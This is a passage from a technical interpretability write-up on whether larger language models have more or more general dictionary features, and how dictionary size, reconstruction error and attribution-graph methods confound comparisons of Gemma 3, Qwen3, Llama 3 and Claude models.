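|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.855 (1B) | 0.877 (4B) |
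| Qwen3 | 0.837 (1.7B), 0.864 (4B) | 0.876 (8B) |
| Llama 3 | 0.861 (1B) | 0.883 (8B) |

The score rises with size in all three families, much as probes in Pythia needed fewer neurons in larger models. In both cases, part of the trend may come from larger models having more neurons and layers to choose from. A neuron can also score well without being narrow. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, single neurons averaged between 0.85 and 0.89 on two-word phrases, depending on the layer, but the example that activated a neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase.

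Explanation scores for dictionary features show a clear trend, but it reflects changes in the dictionaries used to study the models, not in the models themselves. In several models, Ameisen and colleagues got higher scores from larger dictionaries that they had also trained for longer.

### Features shared between languages

So far, more features has meant more specific ones. A larger model could also have more general features. It would be hard to attribute these to a larger dictionary, since larger dictionaries tend to split features. One way to test for general features is to check whether a model represents "the opposite of small" once and uses it in English, French and Chinese, or has a separate feature for each language.

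In a companion study to *Circuit Tracing*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) recorded which features were active on a text and on its translation, and measured sharing as the number active on both divided by the number active on either. They found more sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. We wouldn't expect a random network to treat a word and its translation alike, so this sharing is better evidence of learning than an interpretability score.

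The two models' dictionaries may still have differed in quality. Ameisen and colleagues report the best dictionaries they trained for Haiku and for a small 18-layer model.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

If the comparison of languages used dictionaries like these, they could bias measured sharing up or down. Haiku's larger dictionary lets features split more by language, which would lower sharing. But it also fails to reconstruct nearly twice as much of the activations, and if the missing part is mostly fine detail, such as differences between languages, measured sharing will be too high. Subtracting the overlap between unrelated texts corrects for the larger number of active features, but not for the missing detail. Researchers could measure sharing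 with several dictionary sizes in each model. If Haiku still had more sharing at equal reconstruction error, the difference would come from the model rather than the dictionary.

Some independent evidence supports general features in large models. Many of the features Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same concept in several languages, and Ameisen and colleagues describe Haiku's features as often richer than the 18-layer model's. However, the first finding lacks a comparison with a smaller model, and the second is a judgement based on examples.

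### Attribution graphs

Researchers also use dictionary features as the parts of a circuit. An attribution graph is a circuit for one prompt, with features in place of heads and MLP blocks. Ameisen and colleagues build it in four steps:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the output of the MLP blocks in that layer and all later ones.
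2. They run the prompt with these predictions in place of the MLP outputs. Wherever a prediction is off, they add an error node that supplies the difference, so the model's output stays exactly the same.
3. They hold the attention weights and the normalisation at their original values. The effect of one feature on another is then its activation multiplied by a fixed weight.
4. They prune the features and connections with little influence on the output.

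The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, a path runs from each of the last three words to features for saying that word's first letter, and from there to the answer.

The number of nodes depends on how much the researchers prune. For another acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, while other settings left between 27 and 236. The researchers track what is lost with a completeness score, which estimates how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features instead of errors. The score ranged from 0.58 for the smallest of these graphs to 0.87 for the largest.

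An error node has no inputs, so tracing stops there, and differences in error between models compound along a circuit. If a model reaches its answer in five steps and the dictionary has a 90% chance of containing a feature for each step, a researcher can trace the whole chain 59% of the time. At 80%, the figure falls to 33%. A model with a poorer dictionary will seem to use shorter and simpler circuits because researchers cannot see the rest of each circuit. In one extreme case, a model refused a request to write malware in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why it refused.

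The dictionaries for the 18-layer model and Haiku also differ in the number of active features per token, which pushes graph size in the other direction. A ten-token prompt starts with 880 feature nodes in the 18-layer model, at 88 active features per token, and 2,350 in Haiku, at 235. Before any pruning, Haiku's graph would be 2.7 times as large even if the two models did the task in the same way. A difference in graph size could count as a difference between circuits only if the dictionaries matched in both error and number of active features.

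The type of dictionary also affects how long a circuit appears to be. For a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The cross-layer version replaces a run of similar features in successive layers with a single feature. A larger model with spare depth might repeat a step over more layers, and the repetition would not appear in a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder.

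Attribution graphs don't show why attention heads attend to particular tokens. When Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the predicted "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model found it by matching "Aunt". The graphs also don't show how the model selects the letter of its answer to a multiple-choice question, which Lieberum and colleagues traced in Chinchilla. They therefore can't replace head counts in a comparison across model sizes.

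### A partly matched comparison in Gemma 3

Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries that Google released for its Gemma 3 models, provides nearly the same instrument at every model size. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined its transcoders for four models. Each transcoder has 262,000 entries, with between 41 and 47 active per token. The table shows results for the layer two thirds of the way through each model. The last column gives the number of neuron features divided by twice the number of neurons in the block, since each neuron can be active in two directions.

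| Model | Neurons in the MLP block | Live entries | Neuron features | Share of all activity from neuron features | Neuron features per signed neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 6,912 | 193,000 | 15,000 | 57.9% | 1.1 |
| 4B | 10,240 | 175,000 | 23,000 | 63.8% | 1.1 |
| 12B | 15,360 | 165,000 | 41,000 | 73.7% | 1.3 |
| 27B | 21,504 | 194,000 | 97,000 | 82.8% | 2.3 |

The 27B and 1B models have almost exactly the same number of live dictionary entries, and the models between them in size have fewer. The dictionary has the same limit for every model, so similar counts don't mean that the models represent equally many concepts. They do show that we can infer little about a model's size from the count when the settings are the same.

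The Qwen3 transcoders all have 164,000 entries, and the number of live ones rises from 140,000 in the 1.7B model to 162,000 in the 14B model. The number of active entries per token also rises, from 19 to 56. In Gemma 3 4B, raising the number of active entries per token from 47 to 154 was enough on its own to increase live entries from 175,000 to 200,000, so the rise in Qwen3 may have the same cause.

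Neuron features become more common in larger Gemma models. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this to the number of neurons, which grows while the dictionary stays the same size. That explains only part of the increase, because the 27B block has three times as many neurons as the 1B block but over six times as many neuron features. In the 27B model, several dictionary entries often match the same neuron.

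The increase could mean that individual neurons are more meaningful units in larger models, which would fit Dravid and colleagues' finding of more selective shared neurons. But the dictionary size is fixed, so larger models have fewer entries per neuron, with 38 at 1B and 12 at 27B. On Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 25% of all activity in the smallest transcoder tested and 13% in the largest. A relatively small dictionary therefore raises their share even when the model stays the same, at least in that training setup.

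A fully matched comparison would have to control the following.

| What to match | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Text, number of training tokens and relative depth of the layer | One dictionary has seen more rare concepts, or comes from an easier layer |
| Training method and program | Live entries differ up to eightfold on the same layer |
| Active entries per token | More active entries mean more live ones and larger graphs |
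| Reconstruction error | Circuits in the worse-explained model look simpler |
| Rule for counting a feature | Dead, duplicate and one-off entries inflate the count |

Researchers can't match dictionary size, number of active entries and error all at once, because in the GPT-4 series a larger model needed a larger dictionary to reach the same error with the same number of active entries. They therefore have to train dictionaries of several sizes on each model and compare the whole curves. At equal error, they could count the features that recur in a second run and change the output when ablated, then subtract the number found in a random network of the same size. If the larger model still had more, the extra features would be hard to attribute to a stronger instrument.

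Another option is to train a single dictionary to reconstruct both models' activations on the same text, with a separate direction in each model for every entry. An entry with a clear direction in the large model and almost none in the small one would be a candidate for a concept that only the large model represents. Dictionary size and text would be the same for both models, and a concept they share would be less likely to split differently in each. However, training would tend to give the larger model more of the entries, because its activations are harder to reconstruct and so leave more error to remove. Pairing two models of the same size trained from different seeds would show how many entries have a clear direction in only one model when neither is larger.
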